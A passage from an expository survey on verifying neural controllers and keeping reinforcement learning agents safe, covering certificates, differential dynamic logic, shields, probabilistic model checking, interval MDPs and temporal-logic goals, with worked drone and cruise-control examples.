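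To guarantee that the drone also arrives rather than wandering forever, V has to fall on average by some minimum amount. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a certificate of this general kind for machines under continuous random disturbance. It guarantees a probability of at least 1 − 1/β of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state, where the certificate determines β. The method can train the controller and the certificate together for a probability the user chooses in advance.

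### Proving the rules first

Another way to cover unlimited time is to prove a set of safe rules and then show that the network always obeys them. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, do this in a language for programs that mix control decisions with differential equations. In their version of cruise control, the lead car keeps a constant speed, and the statement to prove has the form

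safe start → [(control; motion)*] gap > 0.

The star means "any number of repetitions", and the brackets mean "after every possible run". The control part is an envelope, which lists permitted commands without choosing between them. It always permits full braking, and it permits other commands if they leave enough room to brake later. A person proves the statement with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and after every repetition.

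Suppose the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, is closing the gap at 10 metres per second, and updates its command every 0.1 seconds. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared until the next update, the gap shrinks by 1.01 metres and the closing speed rises to 10.2 metres per second. The car then needs 10.2²/(2 × 5), or about 10.4 metres, to brake until it is no longer closing the gap. The envelope can therefore permit this command if the gap is more than about 11.4 metres.

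From the envelope, a program derives a formula that specifies which outputs are acceptable for each input. The remaining task is to prove that the network obeys this formula in every state that satisfies the invariant. That is an open-loop check, but because the theorem prover has already dealt with the motion, the result is a closed-loop guarantee for any length of trip. (Fulton and Platzer had earlier used such formulas to check commands while a system runs.)

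Standard network verifiers cannot handle the formula directly because it contains squares and products and combines many cases. Teuber and colleagues approximate the curved boundaries with straight pieces, pass the resulting queries to an existing verifier, and check any counterexample against the exact formula. In their aircraft study, naively rewriting the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, but their method produced about 19,000.

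That study concerned networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, with 270 ReLU units each. Teuber and colleagues reused an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe, and considered only intruders in level flight. They checked eight networks, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict", and found two safe and six unsafe. The proofs took about 20 minutes each. For each unsafe network, the tool took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to list every region of failure, and there were between 5,259 and 49,428 of them. In one failure, a network that has advised a climb then commands a descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The two networks that were safe against level intruders failed in some encounters when the intruder was climbing or descending.

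Teuber and colleagues criticise reachability tools for proofs that cover only seconds of operation, and learned certificates for poor scalability. The first criticism still applies to the 2026 competition. The second is weaker now that Vertovec and colleagues have verified much larger certificates. The logical approach is also limited, because somebody has to find an envelope and prove it safe. That is practical for cruise control and aircraft, which control engineers have studied for decades, but much harder for a new kind of robot.

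### The model has to be right

Reachability analysis, certificates and differential dynamic logic all depend on a trusted model of how the machine moves, and small changes to the model can reverse the result. In the single pendulum problem, three tools modelled the network as updating its command every 0.05 seconds and proved the property. The fourth, immrax, modelled the updates as continuous and found a violation with the same network. In another ARCH problem, networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid a second aircraft. When the pilot's aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, the networks keep the two apart if the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

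The machine's surroundings can also change after the proof. *VeRecycle* (2025) considers a probabilistic certificate for a system that moves around a square area where someone later spills water. The old certificate was made for the dry surface, so the method tries to recover whatever part of the guarantee still holds.

*Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) learns a certificate from recorded trajectories instead of equations of motion, then calculates how likely the certificate is to be valid for a new trajectory. This helps when nobody can write down a good model, but the guarantee is probabilistic and holds only if the new trajectory arises under the same conditions as the recorded ones.

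## How does a shield keep a learning agent safe?

A shield checks each of a learning agent's actions before it takes effect, from the start of training, and the agent learns as usual within the limits the shield sets. A proof about a finished policy can't prevent crashes during training, when a drone that has never hit a wall has not yet learned to avoid one.

### Where the idea came from

Könighofer and colleagues relate shielding to supervisory control, a theory that Ramadge and Wonham published in 1987. The theory concerns systems such as factories, where events happen one at a time. A supervisor watches these events and can disable some, such as starting a machine, to keep the system from violating its specification. It cannot disable others, such as a breakdown, so it has to act early enough that no series of breakdowns can cause a violation. The supervisor only rules events out and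 does not choose among the rest.

The Simplex architecture, from control engineering, uses two controllers. A complicated controller with good performance normally runs the machine, and a simple, trusted one takes over before the machine reaches a state the simple controller couldn't recover from. A shield usually overrules one action at a time and then lets the learned controller carry on.

In 2015 Roderick Bloem and colleagues showed how to construct a shield automatically from a specification. Their shields corrected the outputs of reactive systems, which respond continually to inputs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which they presented at AAAI in 2018.

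### Treating the environment as an opponent

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield before training. They need a safety specification and a rough model of the environment, which lists what can happen after each action but not how likely each result is. They then treat the problem as a game in which the agent chooses an action, an opponent chooses any result the model allows, and the agent loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state.

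Suppose a building fills cells 5A to 5D of the drone's grid, and the drone can only fly north or east. The opponent decides when the wind turns either move into a diagonal one to the northeast.

1. Mark the building cells as unsafe.
2. Add every cell where the opponent can force the drone into a marked cell, whatever the drone does. From 4A, flying east hits the building, and flying north may end in 5B. Cells 4B and 4C are dangerous for the same reason. Cell 4D is not, because flying north from there leads to 4E or 5E, which are both clear.
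3. Repeat with the larger set. The second round adds 3A and 3B, and the third adds 2A.
4. Stop when a round adds nothing, which happens here in the fourth.

The shield permits an action only if all its possible results lie outside the marked set. From 2B, it permits north but blocks east, which could lead to 3B. It never lets the drone enter 2A, although two clear cells separate 2A from the building. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the graph of states and moves.

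Specifications can also involve time. One example in the 2017 paper is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and flows out at up to 1 litre a second. Once the valve is opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The game therefore has to record both the water level and the valve's recent history, which gives it 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. Within these limits, an agent can learn which water levels save the most energy.

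Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield is correct, meaning that no violation occurs while the environment behaves as the model allows. They also proved that it interferes as little as possible, meaning that it blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in at least one environment that fits the model. A vague model fits many environments, so a shield built from it is cautious.

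### Blocking a choice or replacing it

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before the agent chooses. This is easy with common learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. Alternatively, the shield can check the action after the agent chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. This also works with a finished policy that nobody can retrain.

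Replacing an agent's action complicates learning because the reward comes from an action the agent didn't choose. Suppose the drone in 2B chooses east, the shield sends it north, and the flight earns a reward of 1. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to treat the rejected choice. The training program can punish "east", which makes the agent less likely to choose it again but doesn't rule it out. It can instead credit "east" with the reward, but then the agent may learn to prefer an action that is safe only because the shield replaces it. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to "north", the action the drone carried out.

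If a learning algorithm is guaranteed to converge on ordinary MDPs, it also converges with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. This requires the shield's rules to stay fixed during training, including the probabilities of any replacement actions it picks at random. The agent must also be able to observe any memory that the shield uses, such as the time since the valve last moved. The agent then finds the best policy that the shield permits. Deep reinforcement learning generally has no convergence guarantee to preserve, so the evidence there comes from experiments.

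In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a deep network learned to drive a car around a block. The shield took two seconds to compute. The car with a shield never crashed and learned faster, while the car without one was still crashing at the end of training. In another experiment, a robot had to visit two areas while a second robot circled between them. The only version of the shielded agent that found the best path offered the shield three actions in order of preference and received no penalty for the rejected ones. So the way a shield replaces unsafe actions can affect how well the agent learns, even when every version is safe.

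Könighofer and colleagues tested a drone that had to deliver a parcel while avoiding buildings and another drone. Their shield assumed that the other drone was trying to ram the delivery drone. The shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions. The shield handled the hard part of this task, which was avoiding the other drone, so the speed-up may be smaller in tasks that are hard for other reasons.

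Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) point out in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that a robot whose shield steps in only at the last moment may oscillate at the edge of the safe region, or get stuck and never finish its task. Their shield checks whether the policy will remain safe for the next several steps. If not, it simulates what would happen with the shield on and temporarily adjusts the agent's estimates of which actions are worthwhile. In grid experiments, looking a few steps ahead was sometimes enough to find the best route.

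### A shield from a theorem prover

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, independently developed a related method for machines whose position and speed vary continuously, which a finite game can only approximate. They start with a set of permitted commands that a person has proved safe in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Teuber and colleagues later used on networks that were already trained.

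A program turns the proved statement into two checks that run alongside the agent. The controller monitor checks that a command is permitted. The model monitor checks that the machine's last movement matched the equations of motion. If a car at 10 metres a second accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for 0.1 seconds, it should reach 10.2 metres a second and travel 1.01 metres. If the road is icy and the car reaches only 10.05 metres a second, the model monitor's check fails.

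While the model monitor succeeds, the agent may choose only commands that pass the controller monitor. Fulton and Platzer proved that the safety result carries over to the learning agent under these conditions. Once the model monitor fails, the proof no longer applies, so the agent may try any command. Fulton and Platzer use the distance from the modelled conditions as a reward signal to encourage the agent to return to those conditions. This reduced the number of unsafe states in a simple cruise control simulation, although they call their experiments preliminary.

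The monitor can detect a mismatch only after it has happened, which may be too late to brake on ice, but it does show that the guarantee no longer holds. In the game used by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins once an observation contradicts the model, so the shield permits every action from then on.

### Accepting a small risk

Treating the environment as an opponent is often too pessimistic. Motors and sensors occasionally fail, and if the opponent could make them fail at any moment, there might be no safe action left. A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within *h* steps is at most ε, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The number of steps has to be limited because even a tiny risk, repeated forever, makes an accident almost certain.

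The assumption about later caution is a weakness, as an example from Könighofer and colleagues shows. An agent takes four steps, and at each one it can choose A, which is safe, or B, which leads to disaster with a probability of 10 percent. The total risk of disaster over the four steps is also limited to 10 percent. At the first step the shield permits B, because the agent could choose A from then on. If the agent survives, the shield permits B at each later step by the same calculation. An agent that always chooses B therefore has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.39 percent.

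Könighofer and colleagues accept this. A shield could permit B only once, but they consider such shields conservative and hard to compute, and note that these shields restrict an agent because of risks it has already survived. Forbidding B altogether would work here, but in another environment the same rule can leave an agent with no permitted action. Their choice is reasonable if the limit is meant to control the danger from now on, but not if the operator has promised that at most one mission in ten will fail, because every risk taken during a mission then counts.

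Researchers tested probabilistic shields on a drone that delivers parcels in wind. In each cell, the wind had a 5 percent chance of pushing the drone off course. The shields looked 20 steps ahead, with risk limits of 0, 3 and 5 percent. Stricter limits led to fewer crashes. The agents with limits of 3 and 5 percent learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded and zero-risk agents. They flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them than the unshielded agent did, while the zero-risk agent flew all the way around the buildings.

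Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield cannot, in general, enforce a limit on the whole run without blocking some policies that respect it. Suppose a coin toss sends a drone down one of two streets. In either street it can fly on safely or turn into a wall, and the probability of a crash must not exceed 50 percent. A policy that crashes in only one of the streets is within the limit, but a policy that crashes in both is not. When the drone turns towards the wall in the first street, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the second. If the shield blocks the turn, it interferes with the policy that crashes only in the first street. If it permits the turn, it must block the turn in the second street, which interferes with the policy that crashes only there.

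### A risk budget for the whole run

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, enforce a limit on the whole run by making the agent plan its risks. They add a number *q* to each state, which works as a budget for the remaining risk and starts at the overall limit. When the agent chooses an action *a* in state *s*, it also declares a budget *q*(*s′*) for each state *s′* that might follow. The shield requires

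Σ P(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · *q*(*s′*) ≤ *q*,

where the sum covers all possible next states. No budget may be smaller than the lowest risk achievable from that state, so an unsafe state always needs a budget of 1.

In the four-step example, *q* starts at 0.1. If the agent chooses B, disaster uses up 0.1 × 1, the whole budget, so the budget after survival must be 0 and the agent can never choose B again. With a starting budget of 0.2, the agent could choose B once and have about 0.111 left, then choose it again and have about 0.012 left. That isn't enough to choose B a third time with certainty, but the agent could choose it with a probability of about 12 percent, which would bring its total risk to exactly 20 percent.

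Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that no policy in this enlarged model exceeds the overall limit, even while the agent is learning. If the lowest achievable risks are known exactly, the best policy in the enlarged model is also the best safe policy in the original. The result of Heck and colleagues does not rule this out, because the agent must divide its budget between the two streets before the coin toss, which gives the shield information that an ordinary shield lacks.

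The method needs a finite model with known probabilities for everything that affects safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested it on six simulated tasks, including a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states. The shielded agents stayed within their safety limits throughout training and outperformed two methods from constrained reinforcement learning, which limit unsafe behaviour on average without blocking actions. They usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent. The difference in speed was much larger when the agent had to cross a bridge over lava, because the unshielded agent took a short, dangerous route that the shielded one could not use. *ProSh: Probabilistic Shielding for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is for agents that learn without building a model of their environment.

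Heck and colleagues also built shields for agents that don't declare budgets. The shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then goes through recorded flights and adds the agent's choices one at a time, keeping each addition only if the worst policy the shield would then permit stays within the limit. The order matters because an unimportant choice added early can use up risk that a more useful one needs. An online version learns from the agent's own flights. It blocks a risky choice the first time and can permit it from the next flight on.

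The table shows results for a delivery drone that had learned to maximise its reward without regard for safety. The limit on the probability of a crash was 20 percent. The older probabilistic shield compares the risk of each action with that of the safest action.

| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of the agent's choices permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Classical, no risk allowed | 0% | 21% |
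| Older probabilistic shield | 24% | 100% |
| New, built from recorded flights | 20% | 66% |
| New, built online | 16% | 54% |

The older shield had no effect in this case. The new shields have to remember what happened earlier in the flight, but even the slowest made about 700 decisions a second.

### Unclear sensors and continuous motion

All these shields assume that the drone knows which cell it is in. If it doesn't, a cautious shield can track every cell where the drone might be and permit only actions that are safe from all of them. Suppose the drone could be in 1B or 2B. Flying east is safe from 1B but not from 2B, which has the tall building to its east, so the shield blocks it. Finding the best policy under partial observation is computationally very hard, and some versions of the problem are undecidable. But Könighofer and colleagues cite Carr and colleagues (2023), whose cautious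 shields guaranteed safety in such environments and could also speed up learning, especially when rewards were rare.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) deals with sensors that may be wrong. Its shield combines the agent's policy with the uncertain readings to produce a safer policy, rather than classifying actions simply as safe or unsafe. The calculation is differentiable, so gradients can pass through the shield as the agent learns. This method balances safety against reward, which is a weaker aim than ruling out every violation.

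Sometimes no action satisfies a shield's requirements. For example, a robot required to stay at least a metre from every wall cannot comply in a corridor 1.5 metres wide. In a finite game, constructing the shield reveals such conflicts, but with continuous measurements nobody can list all the situations. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a logic with real numbers to check before deployment that every possible situation has at least one safe action. If the check fails, the designer has to change the requirements or the system. When the shield rejects an action the robot proposes, it substitutes the closest safe one.

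Kim and colleagues tested their shield on a robot that navigates with a laser range finder and no map. Without the shield, the robot reached its target 98.1 percent of the time and collided 1.2 percent of the time. They report that the shield kept the robot safe without reducing its success rate. They also used it to stop the robot from going in circles, by forbidding it to return to a place too soon. Requirements that involve memory can make the advance check run forever, so they allow only those for which the current state and action fully determine the relevant next values, which excludes cases where random gusts of wind affect those values.

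Other researchers divide the continuous space into cells or follow sets of states with zonotopes, the shapes that some network verifiers use. In recovery-based shielding, a backup policy steers the system back to safety, much as in Simplex. *RECREG* (2026) develops shields of this kind for requirements that a finite automaton can track, such as the three-second rule for the valve.

### Objections and replies

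Some researchers worry that a shield prevents an agent from learning what it needs to know. Könighofer and colleagues agree that visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task, and that a restrictive shield may keep it from finding the best policy. In their experiment with a drone in wind, the shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to take the long way round, which lowered its final reward, while the shields that allowed a small risk helped it learn faster. A designer can start with a strict shield and relax it as the agent improves, but the convergence argument then applies only once the shield stops changing.

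Scale is a harder problem, because a shield needs a model of the environment that a computer can search. Designers shrink the model by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination or the coins in Pac-Man. Another approach is for the shield to look just a few steps ahead while the agent is running. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more. Guarantees that cover a whole run have so far come with much smaller models. The largest that Heck and colleagues tested had 87,000 states.

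With a probabilistic shield, an agent can by bad luck reach a state where every action exceeds the risk limit. The shield then needs a fallback, such as braking, landing, or, as in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), permitting only the action with the lowest risk. The fallback limits the damage but can't restore the guarantee. A fixed fallback such as braking may not be available, since an aeroplane, for example, cannot stop in mid-air.

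The most serious objection is that the model may be wrong, as when a building is missing from the drone's map. People may not notice the mistake beforehand, because a shield is usually a huge table of states and permitted actions. Rieder and colleagues make this table easier to inspect by turning it into small decision trees. In their example, a vehicle is 4 metres from an obstacle, and one tree shows that only braking is safe at distances below 5 metres. Another shows how keeping the same speed would lead to a collision. An engineer who knows that the brakes need 6 metres could spot the error.

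Another reply is to learn the model from experience, as *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Earlier, Goodall and Belardinelli developed shields that simulate possible futures in a learned model and intervene if too many are unsafe. Jin and colleagues report that these shields reduced violations in five Atari games and that Goodall and Belardinelli derived bounds on the probability of a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli later extended the method to continuous environments in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024).

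A learned model helps when nobody can write one by hand, but it is least reliable in situations the agent has rarely experienced, which for a well-shielded agent include dangerous ones. Heck and colleagues note that their shields can give provable safety with a learned model only if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed.

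## What did probabilistic model checking bring to reinforcement learning?

To compute a probabilistic shield, a program has to work out risks in an MDP. Researchers in probabilistic verification had been building tools for this since long before deep reinforcement learning. Two of the best known, PRISM and Storm, take a written MDP and a question about it, such as how likely a crash is. Simplified a little, a line of PRISM's language looks like this:

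[push on] street → 0.6: delivered + 0.1: crashed + 0.3: street

A drone that continues along the street delivers its parcel with probability 0.6 and crashes with probability 0.1. Otherwise, the wind blows it back to its starting point.

Reinforcement learning assumes an environment of the same form, except that the agent doesn't know the probabilities. The two fields also share a central calculation. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that "policy evaluation" in reinforcement learning amounts to model checking the Markov chain that the policy produces. Verification researchers therefore already had much of what they needed, but they still had to deal with neural network policies and with probabilities that nobody knows exactly.

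### From a policy to an equation

Once a policy π has fixed the action in every state, the chance of moving from *s* to *s′* is simply P(*s*, π(*s*), *s′*). Let *x*(*s*) be the probability of ever reaching a bad state from *s*. Then

- *x*(*s*) = 1 if *s* is bad,
- *x*(*s*) = 0 if no path from *s* leads to a bad state,
- *x*(*s*) = Σ P(*s*, π(*s*), *s′*) · *x*(*s′*) otherwise, where the sum covers all possible next states.

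The drone example has three states. A crash is bad, so *x*(crashed) = 1. The drone stops after a delivery, so *x*(delivered) = 0. If the policy is to push on, the remaining equation is

*x*(street) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × *x*(street),

which gives *x*(street) = 0.1/0.7, or about 14 percent. This one equation covers flights of every length, including those in which the wind blows the drone back fifty times.

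Suppose the drone can also creep forward, which leads to a delivery with probability 0.2, a crash with probability 0.02, and no progress otherwise. The equation becomes *x* = 0.02 + 0.78*x*, so the risk of a crash is about 9 percent. Creeping is five times less likely than pushing on to cause a crash at each step, but it reduces the overall risk by much less because the drone spends longer in the street. If the specification limits the probability of a crash to 10 percent, creeping satisfies it but pushing on does not.

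A model checker can also find the lowest and highest risk over all policies by taking the minimum or maximum over the actions in each equation. Comparing a learned policy's risk with these limits shows how much the policy could still improve.

### Asking the network for its actions

The equations require only the action that the policy takes in each state, so the model checker doesn't need access to the network's internals. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) used this in *COOL-MC* to connect trained networks to Storm. Their tool lists the reachable states as an ordinary model checker would, running the network in each new state to get its action, and then passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm. The network can have any architecture, whereas verifiers that check networks in open loop depend heavily on how the network is built.

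The table shows some of the results, all from a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory.

| Problem | States in the full model | States the policy reaches | Time to build the chain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a frozen lake | 17 | 14 | 0.25 s | 18% chance of falling in |
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 252 | 4.8 s | Never runs out of fuel |
| Stock trading | 14,760 | 130 | 0.3 s | No chance of the specified loss |
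| Avoiding two obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 52 min | Solved |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 110 min | Failed during checking |

The saving depends on how much of the environment a policy avoids. The taxi visits only 3 percent of its states. On the 10 × 10 grid, however, the agent and the two obstacles can each be in any of 100 cells, and the policy reaches all 100³ combinations. Fixing the policy still cut the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million, which made the problem solvable. Storm had run out of memory on the full model.

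COOL-MC can also test a policy under conditions it was not trained for. For example, if a taxi's fuel gauge can't distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool lets the taxi take any action the network would choose at any of those levels. Storm then computes the best and worst outcomes.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied the tool to a medical benchmark, an MDP with 717 states that other researchers had built from about 17,000 patient records. At each step, a policy chooses one of 25 combinations of fluids and blood pressure drugs. The probability of survival ranges from 63.3 to 87.5 percent across all possible policies. The trained network achieved the maximum, but it had started by imitating an optimal policy computed by Storm, and a shield had replaced every suboptimal action during the rest of its training.

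Removing the network's 47 inputs one at a time and rechecking the policy was more useful. It showed that the network depended mostly on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. The network may therefore have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, which would be dangerous for patients unlike those in the model. The survival figure alone doesn't reveal this. It also describes the model rather than real patients, because the benchmark groups patients into coarse clusters and reflects treatment between 2001 and 2012.

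COOL-MC uses only the actions a policy chooses, so it can check other kinds of decision-makers too. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) replace the network with language models in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, and *COOL-MC* (2026) examines policies for maintaining a group of bridges. Both require a finite MDP with exact probabilities and a policy whose choice depends only on the current state.

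### Continuous states

A pole balancing on a cart has infinitely many possible angles and speeds, so a tool cannot ask the network about each one. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group the states into boxes, with a range for each variable. In their test problems, a faulty motor carries out each command twice with probability 0.2. Their method, MOSAIC, works as follows:

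1. Take a box of starting states and bound the network's output over it, as open-loop verifiers do.
2. If the network might choose different actions within the box, split the box until each part has a single action. Suppose the pole leans between 2 and 4 degrees, and the network pushes left below 3 degrees and right above. The box then splits at 3 degrees.
3. For each part, calculate a box that contains every state after one push, which has probability 0.8, and another for two pushes, which has probability 0.2.
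4. Repeat from the new boxes for the required number of steps.

The result is a finite MDP whose choices represent uncertainty about which part of a box the pole is in, rather than the agent's actions. PRISM assumes the worst choice every time. For each box, *F*ₖ is the highest probability of failure within *k* steps. It is 1 for any box that touches a failure state. For the other boxes, *F*₀ is 0, and for *k* above 0, PRISM computes the average of *F*ₖ₋₁ over the possible next boxes for each part of the box and takes the largest average. Bacci and Parker proved that the true probability of failure is never higher than this bound.

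They tried the method on a pendulum and on the pole and cart, with networks of three layers of 64 units. For some starting regions the bound on the probability of failure was zero, which rules out failure within the time limit of seven steps, but the training runs had lasted up to 1,000. Even with this short limit, the pendulum model had about 160,000 states, and 225,000 after the tool had split the starting boxes that looked unsafe 50 times. The analysis took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the pole and cart.

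Some policies choose their actions at random, for example to be less predictable to an opponent. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to these policies. The probability of an action can vary within a box, so their model gives each transition a range of probabilities.

### When the probabilities are estimates

Ranges are also useful when the probabilities come from data. Suppose engineers make the drone push on 1,000 times in the street and record 600 deliveries, 100 crashes and 300 returns to the start. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far these shares are likely to be from the true probabilities. For *n* independent tries and an error probability δ, the margin is

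√(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*).

To be 95 percent sure of all three ranges at once, the engineers can allow each an error probability of 5/3 percent. The margin is then just under 0.05, so the probability of a crash is between 0.05 and 0.15, of a return between 0.25 and 0.35, and of a delivery between 0.55 and 0.65.

A model with such ranges is an interval MDP. This is a type of robust MDP, in which an imaginary opponent called nature picks the true probabilities from a permitted set. To find the worst case, the program first gives every outcome its lowest probability. These add up to 0.85 here. It then distributes the remaining 0.15, starting with the worst outcome. The crash gets another 0.10, which brings it to its limit, and the return gets the last 0.05. The equation is now *x* = 0.15 + 0.3*x*, so the risk is at most 21 percent. Starting with the best outcome instead gives a risk of at least 7 percent.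 With 100,000 tries in the same proportions, the risk would be between about 13.6 and 15 percent.

The engineers can now say with 95 percent confidence that the risk is no more than 21 percent, whereas with exact probabilities they could say that it is 14 percent. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) states the general form of this guarantee. If the learned ranges contain the true MDP with probability at least 1 − β, then the policy performs no worse in reality than the calculation predicts, also with probability at least 1 − β. The guarantee can hold even when the prediction is too loose to be useful. With very little data, for example, the upper bound on the risk may be 100 percent.

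*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a learning method. The agent explores optimistically, favouring states that might turn out well, and updates its ranges as it goes. The user can stop at any time and get the policy with the best worst-case performance given the data so far. The method assumes that the user knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. Hoeffding's inequality also requires the probabilities to stay fixed, so a guarantee based on summer flights may fail in winter. The paper also offers a second kind of range, which lacks the Hoeffding guarantee but adapts to such changes by widening when new data contradict the old.

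The bounds tend to become looser in large models. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to dividing the permitted error among more transitions. For a million transitions, the margin after 1,000 tries would nearly double to 0.09, and every action in every state would need its own 1,000 tries. The paper avoids the problem by computing guarantees from complete runs.

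Interval MDPs can also be too pessimistic because they take the worst case separately in each state. That worst case can combine a north wind in one street with a south wind in the next, even if a single wind blows over the whole city. Ruling this out makes the calculation much harder. For discounted rewards, evaluating a policy takes polynomial time if the probabilities in different states vary independently, but is NP-hard if they can depend on each other. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) accounts for shared causes such as the wind, then simplifies the model in ways that keep the guarantee valid. On established test problems, its method produced much tighter estimates than separate intervals.

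AI and formal methods have each drawn on the other's work on robust MDPs. Suilen, Badings and colleagues observe that several of the main algorithms came from AI, while formal methods researchers have the more mature tools. Both PRISM and Storm can now analyse interval MDPs.

### Learning from a logical goal

Formal methods researchers also offered an alternative to rewards. A designer can write the agent's goal in linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic used for the drone and the office robot at the start. The agent then tries to maximise the probability of satisfying that goal.

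The usual method translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of progress. Suppose the drone must collect a parcel and then deliver it without crashing on the way. The automaton has four states: nothing collected, carrying, done, and failed. Pairing each state with each of the grid's 36 cells gives an MDP with 144 states, in which the goal is to reach "done". The agent needs to know the automaton's state because the best direction from a given cell depends on whether it has the parcel.

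Some goals never finish, such as returning to two offices forever. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) explains that these also reduce to reaching a set of states. A program first finds the states from which some policy satisfies the goal with certainty. Finding them requires knowing only which transitions are possible. The remaining task is to maximize the probability of reaching one of them.

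To use ordinary learning algorithms, researchers attach rewards to the automaton, for example one point each time the robot has visited both offices. AI researchers developed a similar automaton, the reward machine, which issues rewards as the task progresses. But discounting later rewards can distort the goal. Suppose one route always reaches the target after 100 steps, and another reaches it after 10 steps but fails half the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the safe route is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, and the risky one 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰, or 0.45, so the agent learns to take the risky route. A factor of 0.999 corrects this example, but other environments would need a factor even closer to 1. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Rajeev Alur and others that no translation into discounted rewards preserves the best policy in every environment.

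*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) sorts the early work by how it deals with such problems. In 2014 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used a relaxed version of the goal that becomes exact only as its settings approach a limit. In the same year, Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu, and separately Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues, obtained guarantees after a finite amount of data, but only by assuming that the user knows something about the environment. More recent methods, including the one in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), use the long-run average reward, which doesn't favour early rewards.

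### Goals that finite data cannot guarantee

Yang and colleagues proved that, for most temporal logic goals, some such assumption is needed to obtain a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. Under this guarantee, the learned policy must be close to the best one with high probability after a number of samples that the user can calculate in advance. The calculation may use the number of states and actions and the desired accuracy and confidence, but not the unknown transition probabilities.

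Their argument uses two environments. An agent stands in front of two buttons. In one environment, pressing the left button opens the door to the goal with probability *p* and pressing the right one opens a trapdoor with probability *p*. In the other environment the buttons are swapped. Most of the time nothing happens. Until something does, the agent has no information about which environment it is in, so it can only guess, and in one of the two environments it will be wrong at least half the time. To fail with probability at most δ in both, it needs at least

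log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*)

samples. For δ = 0.05 that is about 2,300 if *p* is one in a thousand, and 2.3 million if *p* is one in a million. Since *p* can be as small as we like, no number of samples is enough for every environment. Yet the choice of button matters completely, because an agent that keeps pressing will eventually end up behind one door or the other.

Yang and colleagues extended this to every LTL formula whose truth can depend on an unlimited stretch of time, including both "eventually reach the goal" and "never fall through the trapdoor". It does not apply to formulas that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps, such as "reach the goal within 100 steps" or "do not crash in the next 1,000 steps". With such a limit, an event rare enough to go unnoticed is also unlikely to affect the outcome. Discounted rewards are exempt for a similar reason, since anything far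 in the future counts for almost nothing.

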